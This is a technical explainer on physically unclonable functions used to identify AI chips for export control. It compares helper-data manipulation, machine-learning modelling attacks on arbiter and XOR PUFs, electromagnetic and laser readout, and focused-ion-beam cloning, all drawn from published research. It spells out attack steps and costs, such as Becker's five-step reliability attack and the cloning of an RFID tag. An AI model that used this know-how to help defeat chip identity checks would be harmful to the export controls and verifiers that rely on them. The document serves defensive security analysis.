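Soft-decision decoding needs fewer cells than ordinary decoding because it gives more weight to reliable cells instead of counting every cell equally. For example, a bit might be repeated in three cells. Two of them, each wrong 40 per cent of the time, read 0, and the third, wrong 1 per cent of the time, reads 1. A majority vote gives 0. But the probability of these readings is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.158 if the true bit is 1 and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0036 if it is 0, so the bit is 44 times as likely to be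 1.

The original soft-decision method publishes each cell's error rate as helper data. Delvaux and colleagues showed that in a biased memory this can reveal more than the method's inventors thought, because a very stable cell is more likely to have the common value.

More efficient codes need less memory and reduce the danger from bias. At a 15 per cent error rate, the theoretical limit is 0.39 secret bits per cell, so a 128-bit key would need at least about 330 cells, compared with 1,785 in the example. Codes this short cannot reach that limit, but they can come closer than the example does. A code with the same dimension of 131 but half as many cells would guarantee about 86 bits at *h* = 0.95 instead of 42. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) applies a newer family of codes to this problem, aiming for one failure in a billion at error rates of 15 to 25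 per cent.

### When the owner changes the helper data

Dodis and colleagues assume that an attacker only reads the helper data. The owner of an exported chip can also rewrite that data, restart the chip and see whether it still produces a valid signature. From each attempt, the owner learns the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret.

Changing one bit of the helper data has the same effect as flipping one cell. If the key then fails more often, the response already had close to the maximum number of errors the code can correct. An attacker can repeat this for different cells to estimate how reliable each one is. In a biased memory, a cell's reliability is a clue to its value.

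Helper data that selects cells or oscillators is more exposed to attack. If an attacker replaces one selected bit with another and the key still works, the two bits are probably equal. Enough of these comparisons can narrow the whole response to two candidates, each the bitwise complement of the other. Delvaux and Verbauwhede describe partial or complete key recovery for several ring-oscillator designs in *Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation*.

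Splitting the response into sections simplifies decoding but can also help an attacker. If the attacker can test each section separately, four 32-bit sections take at most 4 × 2³² guesses, about 17 billion, instead of 2¹²⁸. Delvaux and colleagues found that commonly used linear codes resist the basic form of this attack, but some less conventional codes do not.

The chip can guard against these attacks by authenticating the helper data. One method stores a single hash computed from both the key and the helper data. After reconstructing the key, the chip recomputes the hash and stops if it does not match. Any change to the helper data causes a failure, whatever the secret is, so the failure reveals nothing about the secret. A hash of the key alone would not prevent this leak, because some changes would pass and others would fail.

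Delvaux and colleagues judged in 2015 that the combined hash gave full protection against attacks through the chip's normal interface. Later work casts doubt on this, because the hash is also public and an attacker who can steer the chip towards a key he can guess can replace the hash too. Formal "robust" fuzzy extractors, which *Non-malleable Fuzzy Extractors* (2024) describes as preventing modified helper data from producing a different key, require a response with high min-entropy. *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited* (Becker, 2017) shows that the original robust construction cannot correct enough errors for practical PUFs. The construction's proof depends on a strict limit on the number of corrected errors, and Becker presents attacks that work against similar designs that lack this limit.

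For an export-controlled chip, a signature from the maker is the stronger option. The maker signs the helper data at enrolment, and the chip checks the signature before using the data. The owner cannot forge the signature, however much he learns about the response. The check also keeps altered data from reaching the decoder, where it could make the decoder's power consumption more revealing. The chip must hold the maker's public key in memory that the owner cannot change, such as fuses or fixed wiring. That key is not secret, and a chip that verifies its firmware in the same way already holds such a key.

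### From the key to a device identity

The chip still has to turn the hashed response, a random-looking string, into a private key and a public key. With elliptic-curve signatures, the private key can be almost any whole number below a fixed limit, so the chip expands the hashed response to the required length with a key-derivation function and uses the result as the private key. It then calculates the public key from the private one. Giving the function a different label for each purpose, such as "device identity", produces separate keys from the same response.

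The chip repeats this calculation at every start-up, so it never has to store the private key or send it anywhere. RSA, an older signature system, needs two large prime numbers. A chip can search for them starting from a fixed seed, but Delvaux and colleagues note that this may take a lot of resources.

Alternatively, the chip can use the PUF key to encrypt a separate identity key and store the encrypted copy in ordinary memory. This lets the maker choose the identity key, replace it, or move it to a new device if the old one breaks. This is a weakness for export control, because someone could also move the key to a decoy. Deriving the identity key directly from the PUF response avoids this, since nobody chooses the key and no copy needs to exist outside the chip.

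Direct derivation makes re-enrolment harder, because a new reference response gives a new key, which requires a new certificate. The chip can sign the certificate request with its old key, as long as that key still works. A regulator could then re-enrol a drifting chip remotely without the risk of enrolling a decoy that lacks the old key. The maker should re-enrol chips sparingly, since each new set of helper data comes from nearly the same cells. Delvaux and colleagues showed in 2016 that repeated sets can reveal which cells are unreliable, and so leak more about a biased response than a single set does.

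The chip has to be re-enrolled before its key fails. It can detect approaching failure by recovering the enrolled response and then counting how many of the 255 groups needed correcting. A new chip might average three corrections, and a rise to ten or twelve would be a clear warning, well before the limit of 18.

If ten million chips each restart once a week, they make 520 million start-ups a year. A failure rate of one in a million, which Delvaux and colleagues give as a common target, would mean about 520 failures a year across the fleet, while one in a billion would mean about one every two years. Another restart will usually fix a failure caused by noise, so a verifier should allow a second attempt before raising an alarm. A restart will not help a chip in which ageing has permanently flipped too many cells. If the fleet's average cell error rate drifted from 15 to 20 per cent, the expected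 number of failures would rise to more than 500,000 a year, many of them repeated failures of the same worn chips.

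## Predicting responses with a learned model

A challenge-response PUF sends its responses to the verifier, so anyone monitoring the connection can record them. In a modelling attack, an attacker collects some of a PUF's challenge-response pairs and trains a program on them to predict the rest. A decoy running that program can then impersonate the chip, and the attacker can copy the program for free.

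The program can make some errors and still pass as the chip, because the verifier has to tolerate errors from the chip itself. A 64-stage arbiter PUF changes nearly 5 per cent of its responses when the temperature changes by 45 °C. A verifier that accepts that many errors would also accept a program that is right 95 per cent of the time.

An eavesdropper gets only the challenge-response pairs that the verifier uses, but the owner of an exported chip can challenge it directly. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues point out in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010) that challenge-response PUFs usually do nothing to prevent this, and that most of the electronic ones run at a few megahertz. At a million challenges per second, an owner could collect 200,000 pairs in a fifth of a second.

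### Finding the separating plane

In the additive delay model, an arbiter's response is the sign of a weighted sum, so a flat surface separates the challenges that give a 1 from those that give a 0. Each recorded pair tells the attacker which side of this surface one point is on. In the earlier four-stage example, the challenge straight, crossed, straight, crossed gave a 0, which means that

*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₃ − *w*₄ + *w*₅ < 0

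With stage 4 straight instead of crossed, the response was 1, so

−*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅ > 0

Together, these pairs show that *w*₃ + *w*₄ is larger than *w*₁ + *w*₂, whatever the value of *w*₅. Each further pair rules out more combinations of weights. The attacker needs only weights that put nearly all points on the correct side, not the true delays in picoseconds.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds such weights by gradual correction. It starts with a guess, calculates the lead *D* for each recorded challenge and converts it into a probability that the response is 1:

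*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*D*))

The probability is near 1 for a large positive lead, near 0 for a large negative lead, and one half for a tie. If *q* is the probability the model gave to the chip's actual response, and *r* is that response coded as +1 or −1, each challenge-response pair changes the weight *w*ᵢ in proportion to *r*(1 − *q*)*x*ᵢ. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore barely change the weights, while confident wrong predictions change them the most.

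Suppose all five weights start at zero, so that *q* is one half for both pairs above. One correction changes the weights to −1, −1, 1, 1 and 0. The true values are 2, −2, 3, 4 and −2, so three of the five already have the right sign. The new weights also correctly predict the response to a challenge the attacker has not seen, with stages 1, 2 and 4 crossed. For a single arbiter, the total error has no false minimum that could trap the corrections, so repeating them leads to the best available solution.

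Rührmair and colleagues found that the number of pairs needed for a *k*-stage arbiter is roughly

*N* ≈ 0.5(*k* + 1)/*ε*

where *ε* is the share of wrong predictions. Doubling the number of stages squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the attacker's work in collecting pairs. In their simulations, 640 pairs were enough to predict a 64-stage arbiter with 95 per cent accuracy, and training took a hundredth of a second. For 99.9 per cent, they needed 18,050 pairs and 0.6 seconds. A 128-stage arbiter took 1,350 and 39,200 pairs for the same two levels, and at most 2.1 seconds.

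### What extra chains cost the attacker

XOR arbiter PUFs are harder to learn. The attacker can still use the delay model, replacing the single weighted sum with a product of several, but the total error now has many false minima. If the corrections lead to one of these, the attacker has to start again from new random weights. Rührmair and colleagues argue that the expected number of restarts grows with the number of terms in the expanded product and shrinks as the attacker collects more pairs. With 64 stages, the product has about 680,000 terms for four chains, 8.3 million for five and 83 million for six.

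The table gives their results for 99 per cent accuracy on simulated circuits. The times are for one processor core in a consumer computer that cost less than €1,000. The results for the Lightweight Secure PUF are for one output bit.

| Circuit | Pairs, 64 stages | Training time | Pairs, 128 stages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 5,570 | 0.51 seconds |
| XOR, 4 chains | 12,000 | 3 min 42 s | 24,000 | 2 h 52 min |
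| XOR, 5 chains | 80,000 | 2 h 8 min | 500,000 | 16 h 36 min |
| XOR, 6 chains | 200,000 | 31 h 1 min | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lightweight Secure, 4 chains | 12,000 | 1 h 28 min | 500,000 | 59 min 42 s |
| Lightweight Secure, 5 chains | 300,000 | 13 h 6 min | 1,000,000 | 267 days |

Logistic regression fails on the feed-forward design in most cases because of the design's sudden jumps. The team instead used an evolution strategy, which generates many random sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the recorded responses, alters them slightly and repeats. This method only needs a model it can run. With 50,000 pairs, the best of 40 attempts was 97 to 99.5 per cent accurate in predicting circuits with six to ten feed-forward loops. A real 64-stage chip with seven loops reproduced its own earlier responses only about 90 per cent of the time.

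In 2010, designers could still protect the XOR design by adding stages, which made the attack much harder without making the output noisier. The team thought that a version with eight chains of 512 stages was feasible to build and that their methods could not break it.

### Tests on real chips

These results depended on the delay model being accurate, so in the 2013 paper Rührmair and colleagues repeated the attack on hardware. They used ten 64-stage arbiters on FPGAs and ten on custom 45-nanometre chips, and collected 200,000 pairs from each. They kept the circuits at room temperature, read each response five times and recorded the majority value.

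On both kinds of chip, training took less than a second and gave more than 95 per cent accuracy with 650 pairs and more than 99 per cent with 6,500. XOR designs with three, four and five chains required 19,500, 39,000 and 78,000 pairs respectively for 99 per cent accuracy. The five-chain attack took 39 minutes on the FPGA data and 18 minutes on the data from the custom chips. The 200,000 pairs available were too few for six chains, and the team estimated that 700,000 would be enough.

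In the 2013 tests, the models predicted the chips' responses more accurately than the chips reproduced them. When the supply voltage varied by 5 per cent, the FPGA arbiters repeated 95.1 per cent of their responses and the custom chips 96.8 per cent. The attacker measures under steady conditions and can average out the noise, while the real chip has to respond under whatever conditions it meets. A verifier therefore cannot exclude the software copy by requiring a closer match, because the genuine chip would fail first.

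### Attacking one chain at a time

The noise that limits an XOR design also gives the attacker information. In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker used this noise to attack each chain of an XOR arbiter PUF separately.

A response flips from one reading to the next only if the two signals in some chain arrive almost together. An attacker who repeats a challenge therefore learns something about the size of one signal's lead over the other, as well as its sign. XOR mixes the signs from all the chains thoroughly, but it does little to hide instability, because a flip in any one chain flips the output. Stable outputs tend to come from challenges that produce a large lead in every chain.

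The attack works as follows:

1. Send each challenge several times, for example five, and score how consistent the responses are.
2. Guess a set of weights for a single chain and calculate its lead for every challenge.
3. Predict a stable response where the lead is larger than some limit, and an unstable one where it is smaller.
4. Measure the correlation between these predictions and the observed stability.
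5. Use an evolution strategy to improve the weights and the limit until the correlation stops rising.

The other chains only add noise to the correlation. For a 128-stage design with eight chains, the attacker searches for 130 numbers at a time instead of all 1,032 weights. Different runs converge on different chains, so the attacker repeats the process until all of them are known. A set of weights and its exact negative predict the same stability, so the attacker uses a few recorded responses to determine whether the final output is reversed.

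Becker tested the attack on simulated 128-stage circuits, with 16 processor cores for each run:

| Chains | Responses that stay the same when repeated | Pairs | Accuracy of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 150,000 | 97.7% | 1.1 hours |
| 8 | 86.2% | 300,000 | 95.7% | 3.4 hours |
| 16 | 76.1% | 500,000 | 90.0% | 34 hours |
| 32 | 63.7% | 2,000,000 | 83.6% | 60 hours |

In the 32-chain test, each chain received its own challenges, and in the 16-chain test a conventional attack found the last three chains. The number of challenge-response pairs the attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of chains, whereas the number needed by earlier attacks grew exponentially. With 32 chains, more than a third of the genuine circuit's responses change when a challenge is repeated, so adding chains would make the circuit too unreliable to use before it stopped the attack.

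Reducing a circuit's noise makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. When Becker cut the noise in an eight-chain circuit to a tenth, the attack needed 2.5 million pairs instead of 300,000. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proposed reducing the noise by majority voting in each chain. They proved that a feasible number of votes can keep even a very large XOR design stable, and argued that no attack known at the time could model it efficiently. However, the range of leads that give unstable responses shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Matching Becker's tenfold reduction would take more than 100 readings per chain for each response bit, and the attacker would need about eight times as many pairs.

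Becker also cloned a commercial product, an RFID tag marketed for protecting medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. The tag used one 64-stage arbiter four times per output bit, with the challenge bits in a different order each time, and combined the results by XOR. Conventional logistic regression was enough to break it. Four runs of the authentication protocol took 172 milliseconds and gave 1,024 response bits, from which a laptop computed a model in about 40 seconds. The model was right 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the tag itself. The attack worked on all ten tags tested, and the seller's own software accepted a copy running on a programmable card that cost less than $25. An RFID reader could collect the responses from a tag in a wallet in someone's back pocket.

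The tag's slow radio link still supplied more than 350,000 response bits a minute, or about half a billion a day. The owner of an AI chip would have years to collect responses over a much faster connection.

### Later designs and later attacks

The interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was meant to resist both kinds of attack. In 2020 a team that included three of its designers published an attack that modelled its upper and lower layers in turn.

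This is possible because the bit that the upper layer inserts into the lower layer's challenge affects the response only about half the time. An attacker who guesses the inserted bits at random gets half of them wrong, but only about a quarter of the training examples then have a misleading response, so the attacker can still learn a rough model of the lower layer. For the challenges where the inserted bit matters, the attacker uses this model to infer the bit's value, then trains a model of the upper layer on the inferred values. Better guesses for the inserted bits then improve the model of the lower layer.

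*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers have repeatedly tested new circuits against known attacks, only for better attacks to break them. A heterogeneous feed-forward design, which combines chains with different loops, remained unbroken from 2020 to 2024. The broken circuits had often passed standard tests of randomness and uniqueness, so passing those tests is weak evidence of resistance to modelling.

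Recent attacks also need less knowledge of the circuit. Fei and colleagues designed a 2024 attack for an attacker with minimal knowledge and compared it with an earlier one based on neural networks. To exceed 90 per cent accuracy on six chains, their attack needed 800,000 pairs and the earlier one needed 2 million. For seven chains, the numbers rose to 2.4 million and 20 million. These are more pairs than logistic regression used for six chains in 2010, but at a million pairs per second, an owner could collect 20 million in 20 seconds.

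An owner can also choose the challenges instead of recording random ones, as in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023). In an August 2026 survey, Karimian still lists modelling among the problems PUF designers must address.

### A bound that does not depend on the learner

Failed attacks cannot prove that a circuit is secure, since a better learner may succeed. Fei and colleagues therefore tried to calculate how predictable a design is without training a model. In their test, an attacker receives *N* random challenge-response pairs and must predict the response to a new random challenge. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction minus one half.

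Researchers estimate the best accuracy an attacker can achieve from *N* known challenges by simulating at least a million circuits of the same design with random delays. They group the circuits that give identical responses to the known challenges, because the attacker cannot tell these apart, and measure how often the circuits in each group give the same response to new challenges. If 71 per cent of the circuits in a group output 1, the best possible guess is 1, and it is right 71 per cent of the time.

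An arbiter with three weights shows how known responses help predict a new one. Suppose the attacker knows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃, *w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₃ and *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ are all positive, and has to guess the sign of *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *w*₃. If the weights are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the first three sums are all positive in 15.2 per cent of circuits. All four are positive in 10.8 per cent of circuits, so when the first three are positive, guessing "positive" for the fourth is right about 71 per cent of the time. Fei and colleagues give 72 per cent for this example.

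They found that a single known pair makes other responses of a 64-stage arbiter measurably easier to guess, and those of a feed-forward design slightly easier. The same was true of the Configurable Tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit and which nobody had publicly broken. They concluded that it is not secure either.

The method does not fully support that conclusion, because it ignores how much computation an attack requires. A standard cipher with a 128-bit key would fail the same test. A few hundred output bits are enough in principle to identify the key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could predict all later outputs. The cipher is secure because nobody can carry out the search for the key. In Fei and colleagues' own results, adding chains beyond five brings little extra security by their measure, yet one published attack needed three times as many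 pairs for seven chains as for six, and the other needed ten times as many.

Other assumptions make the bound too optimistic for real chips. The simulated delays are perfectly random, while real delays have layout biases that an attacker could learn from other chips. The attacker in the test has no physical access and cannot repeat or choose challenges. The bound therefore does not cover Becker's attack or most attacks that a chip's owner could carry out.

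The simulation also becomes unreliable as *N* grows. Fifteen known responses can form 32,768 patterns, so if the responses are nearly independent, a million circuits give only about 30 per group. Thirty fair coin flips rarely split exactly evenly, so chance alone would look like an average advantage of about 7 percentage points. The method is most useful for comparing designs when the attacker has seen very few pairs, but an export regulator would have to assume the attacker has seen millions.

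### What a failed attack shows

Many proposals still rely on a failed attack as evidence of security. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) describes a PUF for packages of small chips (chiplets) mounted on a layer of silicon wiring called an interposer. The circuit sends signals along two routes through a reconfigurable interposer and detects which arrives first. In simulation, machine-learning attacks predicted the responses with about 47 per cent accuracy, which the team takes as confirmation that the design resists modelling.

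Prediction accuracy near 50 per cent is weak evidence that a PUF is secure, because accuracy tends to jump rather than rise gradually. Fei and colleagues note that unsuccessful attacks stay at 50 to 60 per cent and successful ones jump above 90. In their 2010 experiments, Rührmair and colleagues trained on 24,000 pairs from simulated 128-stage, four-chain circuits, and only 0.6 per cent of the training runs succeeded. A single run would almost certainly have done no better than random guessing, making a breakable circuit look secure. By restarting, the team broke 40 per cent of the circuits, and with 200,000 pairs every run succeeded.

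The InterPUF design also hashes its responses before they leave the interposer. A learner that sees only the hashed values should fail even if the underlying circuit is a plain arbiter PUF, so its failure would be evidence of the hash function's strength, not the PUF's. A more informative test would give the learner the raw responses, the correct delay model, millions of challenge-response pairs and repeated readings. If the learner could then predict the raw responses, the design could still be secure, but its security would depend on keeping those responses inside the interposer.

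### Hashing, query limits and fresh challenges

A controlled PUF surrounds a challenge-response PUF with logic that restricts the challenges and hashes the responses. As long as the attacker sees only hashed values, the attacks described so far have no usable training data. This is the most effective defence, but the chip must correct every error in a response before hashing it, which requires helper data. Becker warns that the helper data can reveal which responses are unreliable, the information his attack needs. A chip with error correction and a hash function also has most of what it needs to produce a fixed key instead.

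Limiting the number of queries helps against eavesdroppers if the design is hard enough to learn. Suppose a verifier checks a chip once a day and receives 256 response bits each time. Within three days, an eavesdropper would collect the 640 challenge-response pairs needed to predict a plain 64-stage arbiter with 95 per cent accuracy. Collecting 200,000 pairs from a six-chain XOR design would take a little over two years, which is well within the working life of an AI chip. If the attacker is the chip's owner, the chip has to enforce the limit itself, with a counter that the owner cannot reset or bypass.

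Using each challenge-response pair only once stops an attacker from replaying a recorded response, but it does not prevent modelling, because the model predicts responses to new challenges. Nor does it prevent Becker's attack if the owner can repeat challenges privately. A chip can prevent such repetition by contributing its own random number to every challenge. The verifier then cannot look up the response in a table recorded at enrolment, so it needs a software model of the PUF. Anyone who steals that model can impersonate the chip, so the verifier has to guard it as carefully as a shared secret key.

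Rührmair and colleagues also mention PUFs made from very large memory arrays in which every response is physically independent of the others, so no model can predict an unread response. These arrays are slow to read, which prevents an attacker from copying all the responses during brief access. This could protect a bank card that a thief holds for an hour, but an owner with several years could read the whole array.

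### Why key-generating PUFs largely escape

An SRAM PUF has one response, which never leaves the chip, so an attacker has no challenge-response pairs to train on. Unlike an arbiter PUF's responses, its start-up bits do not depend on a common set of hidden weights, so knowing one bit gives little help in predicting another, apart from the biases and correlations already described. The chip publishes its public key and signatures, but deriving the private key from them would require breaking the signature scheme.

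The exception is a key-generating PUF built from a challenge-response circuit. An attacker with a model of the circuit could predict the key if the maker chooses the challenges for it after the attacker has had access to the chip. Rührmair and colleagues consider this case rare because the attacker would first have to collect many raw responses by probing the chip's internal wires or running malicious software on it.

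They also point out that an attacker who can probe internal wires must read far more to model the circuit inside a controlled PUF than to break an SRAM PUF, where one complete reading reveals the key.

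## Reading PUF values and stored keys out of a chip

A chip has to read its own key to use it, and someone with the right equipment may be able to read it too. Some attacks only measure a working chip's power consumption or radio emissions. Others look through the back of the die, the piece of silicon inside the package, and the most destructive cut into the circuit. According to Rührmair and colleagues, PUF responses are usually harder to read out than keys in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The published attacks support this claim for a chip that is switched off, but much less for one that is running.

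### Emissions from a running chip

A ring oscillator draws a pulse of current whenever it switches, so its frequency shows up in the electromagnetic field around the chip. If an attacker detects two oscillators running at 2,467 and 2,453 megahertz and can tell which oscillator has which frequency, they know the response bit. Ring oscillators are more exposed than other PUF circuits because they have to run for a relatively long time before their counters differ.

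Merli, Heyszl and colleagues (2013), in *Localized electromagnetic analysis of RO PUFs*, measured and located the emissions of a single oscillator with only three inverters on a Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA. A design protected against an earlier attack, which had measured the whole chip's emissions, was also vulnerable. They proposed interleaving the parts of different oscillators so that their emissions overlap, and randomising the measurement circuit.

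The loop PUF, which measures one oscillator with a challenge and then with the reversed challenge, leaks in a similar way. Tebelmann (2023), in *Side-Channel Analysis and Countermeasures for Physical Unclonable Functions*, attacked it with laboratory equipment and with a power sensor built into another part of the same FPGA. One countermeasure is to apply the two challenges in random order, so that an attacker who sees both frequencies does not know which challenge produced which.

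An SRAM PUF has no repeating signal of this kind, but like every key-generating PUF it needs error correction, and the error-correcting circuit also leaks information. In *Side-Channel Analysis of PUFs and Fuzzy Extractors*, Merli, Schuster and colleagues extracted a PUF-derived key from such a circuit on an FPGA. In *EM side-channel analysis of BCH-based error correction for PUF-based key generation*, Tebelmann, Pehl and Sigl (2017) recovered a complete key from electromagnetic emissions alone, without opening the chip. Their FPGA combined a repetition code with a BCH code, as in the earlier worked example.

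These attacks work because the decoder processes the response XORed with the helper data. The attacker knows the helper data and may be able to change it, and each change flips known bits inside the decoder. For each possible value of a response bit, the attacker predicts how the emissions would vary over many versions of the helper data, then checks which prediction fits the measurements. Testing bits separately or in small groups takes far less work than guessing the whole response. If the helper data is signed, the attacker can't create these variations. Attacks that use a single decoding would get around this defence, but Tebelmann tested them on BCH codes only in simulation.

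A stored key needs no error correction of this kind, so it avoids this leak. With either type of key, the chip then loads the private key into registers and calculates a signature, and an attacker can analyse the emissions from that calculation. A PUF therefore gives an attacker who only measures emissions one more target than a stored key does.

The standard defence is masking, which splits each secret bit into two random bits whose XOR is the secret. The chip chooses a new split every time, so the emissions from either bit alone reveal nothing about the secret.

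### Light through the back of the die

Many layers of metal wiring on the front of a modern chip block the view of the transistors. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the transistors are easier to see from the back, and laboratories that diagnose faulty chips have microscopes for viewing them this way. In a flip-chip package the die lies face down, with its back on top. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues could image an FPGA in such a package without any preparation. They note that flip-chip packages are becoming more common for chips made in processes of 20 nanometres and below.

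Transistors also emit a little infrared light when they switch, and the timing of this light shows when a signal passed. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues used this light to measure the delays in an arbiter PUF on a 180-nanometre programmable chip. Their equipment cost about €30,000 and resolved differences of 6 picoseconds. They changed one challenge bit at a time, measured the effect on each path, and added up these effects to predict the result for other challenges. In one case they predicted a difference of 195 picoseconds between the paths and measured 199.

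This attack needs no responses, so hashing them does not prevent it. Combining several chains by XOR does not help much either, because the attacker can measure each chain separately. The light also revealed the challenge bits, which makes controlled PUFs that hide their challenges vulnerable. Attacking a 64-stage circuit of the same kind would require 65 challenges, one for each weight in the delay model. Measuring two paths per challenge, at 12.5 seconds each, would take less than half an hour in total. However, the experiment used only eight stages, and the team compared the measured path delays instead of including a working arbiter.

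SRAM is easier to read because each cell holds its bit for as long as the power stays on. In one method, a laser warms the transistors one by one. The heat produces a tiny voltage that changes the current through the cell, and where this happens depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Invasive PUF Analysis* to read demonstration SRAM PUFs on two microcontrollers made in processes of about 600 and 300 nanometres. A single scan covered about 500 bytes on the first and 900 on the second, more than the 223 bytes that the 1,785 cells in the earlier worked example would fill. The team also read memory in an Infineon smartcard chip.

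Krachenfels and colleagues applied the same laser method, and a second one based on reflected light, to memory that held keys. Working out which spot in the image belongs to which key bit is the laborious part of such an attack. To automate it, they loaded hundreds of random keys into a chip they controlled and trained neural networks on the resulting images. An attacker could then use the networks to read an unknown key in another chip of the same model.

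| Target | Process | Secret | Estimated cost of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx Kintex UltraScale FPGA, battery-backed memory | 20 nm | 256 bits | $509 |
| Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller, rest of the memory blank | 180 nm | 512 bits | $6,500 |
| The same microcontroller, rest of the memory random | 180 nm | 512 bits | $52,000 |
| Intel Cyclone IV FPGA, registers | 60 nm | 16 bits | $667 |

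These costs assume that the attacker rents a microscope with an operator for $300 an hour. Buying the equipment would cost about $1 million for both methods, or $100,000 for the heating method alone. The estimates are somewhat low because they are mostly based on the fewest images needed to learn individual bits. Locating all 256 bits of the FPGA key took 100 images instead of 50, which would double the cost to about $1,000.

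The networks often read individual bits without error, though they were less accurate on the microcontroller when the rest of its memory held random data. The team tested them only on new images of the same chip. It expected differences between chips to matter less than noise between measurements, but did not demonstrate this.

Masking gives little protection here because the image shows both halves of a masked bit at once. In a trial with the FPGA images, the networks learned to combine the halves for every pair of cells the team tried, but on the microcontroller they did so only for some pairs.

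Small memory cells are a bigger obstacle. The laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, and the battery-backed cells in the 20-nanometre FPGA measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, which is unusually large for that process. An ordinary SRAM cell in a 5-nanometre process occupies about 0.02 square micrometres, so the same spot would cover nearly 40 cells. A special lens can narrow the spot to about 0.2 micrometres, but it would still cover one or two cells. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest that image recognition might separate the overlapping signals, but they had not tried it.

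Timing is another obstacle, because the memory contents must not change during the scan. One image took between 2 and 13 minutes, but a chip can finish a signature in a fraction of a second. An attacker would have to stop the chip's clock at the right moment or find a copy of the key that the chip had not erased. Some cryptographic circuits leave keys in their registers until the power goes off.

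Krachenfels and colleagues exclude keys stored in fuses from their method, because an attacker cannot load a series of known keys into one-time fuses to train the networks. The identity key of Nvidia's H100 is in fuses, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues). *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites the work of Krachenfels and colleagues as evidence that someone could extract the keys in AI chips, but the exclusion of fuse keys means the work supports a narrower claim. An attacker could still target the registers into which the chip copies the key, but would need another way to locate the bits. A PUF block that software cannot write to would create the same difficulty.

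### Cutting into the chip

Invasive attacks use fine needles to tap a chip's wires, or a focused ion beam to cut connections and add new ones. An attacker may not need to touch the PUF. In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues point out that someone who can probe a chip can read the registers that hold the PUF response, or wait until the chip has decrypted the data the key protects and read that. They conclude that a PUF adds only a layer of obfuscation against such an attacker.

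Helfmeier and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing as much as 99 per cent of a die's thickness left the SRAM response unchanged. The transistors that determine the response occupy a thin layer at the front, so most of the silicon behind them can be removed without changing it. PUF designers often assumed that cutting into a chip would change its response and so destroy the key, but Helfmeier and colleagues object that this is "generally assumed and seldom verified".

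The same group had already made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip until its response exactly matched the first chip's. They believed this was the first physical clone of any PUF. The slides by Nedospasov and colleagues show that the edits trimmed or disconnected individual transistors and left the memory working normally.

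This was possible because a start-up bit records only which side of a cell is stronger, not by how much. By weakening one transistor in a cell, Helfmeier and colleagues created a mismatch in the direction they wanted, much larger than the natural mismatches, which had a standard deviation of 30 millivolts in the earlier example. They did not have to reproduce thousands of natural mismatches exactly, which nobody can do. A cell with a natural mismatch of 12 millivolts and a cell with a weakened transistor can both start as 1 practically every time.

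The experiment shows that an attacker can copy a PUF's response even though no manufacturer can control the tiny differences between transistors, which is the usual reason for calling PUFs "unclonable". Many different physical structures produce the same bits, and the attacker has to build only one of them.

Copying a full-size PUF this way would be a lot of work because two chips differ in about half their cells. An exact copy of a 1,785-cell response would need nearly 900 edits, although error correction would let the attacker leave some cells unchanged. A decoy that answers over a network needs only the key, so a physical clone would be more useful against an inspector who visits in person. For example, an owner could edit a damaged accelerator to give the response of a working one that had gone abroad.

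Fuses and antifuses store values as permanent physical changes. Programming a fuse alters a thin conducting link, while programming an antifuse breaks through a thin insulating layer. The damage in an antifuse is tiny and hard to see, so chip makers have often considered antifuses more secure than fuses. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the results of a public challenge to extract a secret from the antifuses of its RP2350 microcontroller, a 40-nanometre chip. The security company IOActive had read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, using a technique common in failure analysis. In its basic form, the technique showed only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, but IOActive thought extra work could distinguish the two cells' values.

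Flash memory also keeps its contents without power. Krachenfels and colleagues cite work that examined it with a scanning electron microscope, but they do not consider direct extraction from protected non-volatile memory straightforward.

### Off, running and in use

The attacks are easier to compare by what the chip is doing at the time.

| State of the chip | Key in fuses or antifuses | Key from an SRAM PUF |
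|---|---|---|
| Switched off | The key is present as permanent physical changes | Only small mismatches between transistors are present |
| Running, key not in use | The key is still in the fuses, and copies may remain in registers | Start-up bits or the key may remain in memory if the chip does not erase them |
| Deriving or using the key | The key passes through wires and registers and into the signature calculation | The same, and the start-up bits and error correction are also exposed |

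The PUF has a clear advantage only when the chip is off. A programmed antifuse differs from an unprogrammed one by a hole in an insulating layer. The two sides of an SRAM cell differ only in atomic-scale details, which typically shift the threshold voltage by tens of millivolts. An attacker would have to measure this difference in well over a thousand unpowered cells. Switching on the chip is far easier, because each cell then amplifies its mismatch into a full logic one or zero.

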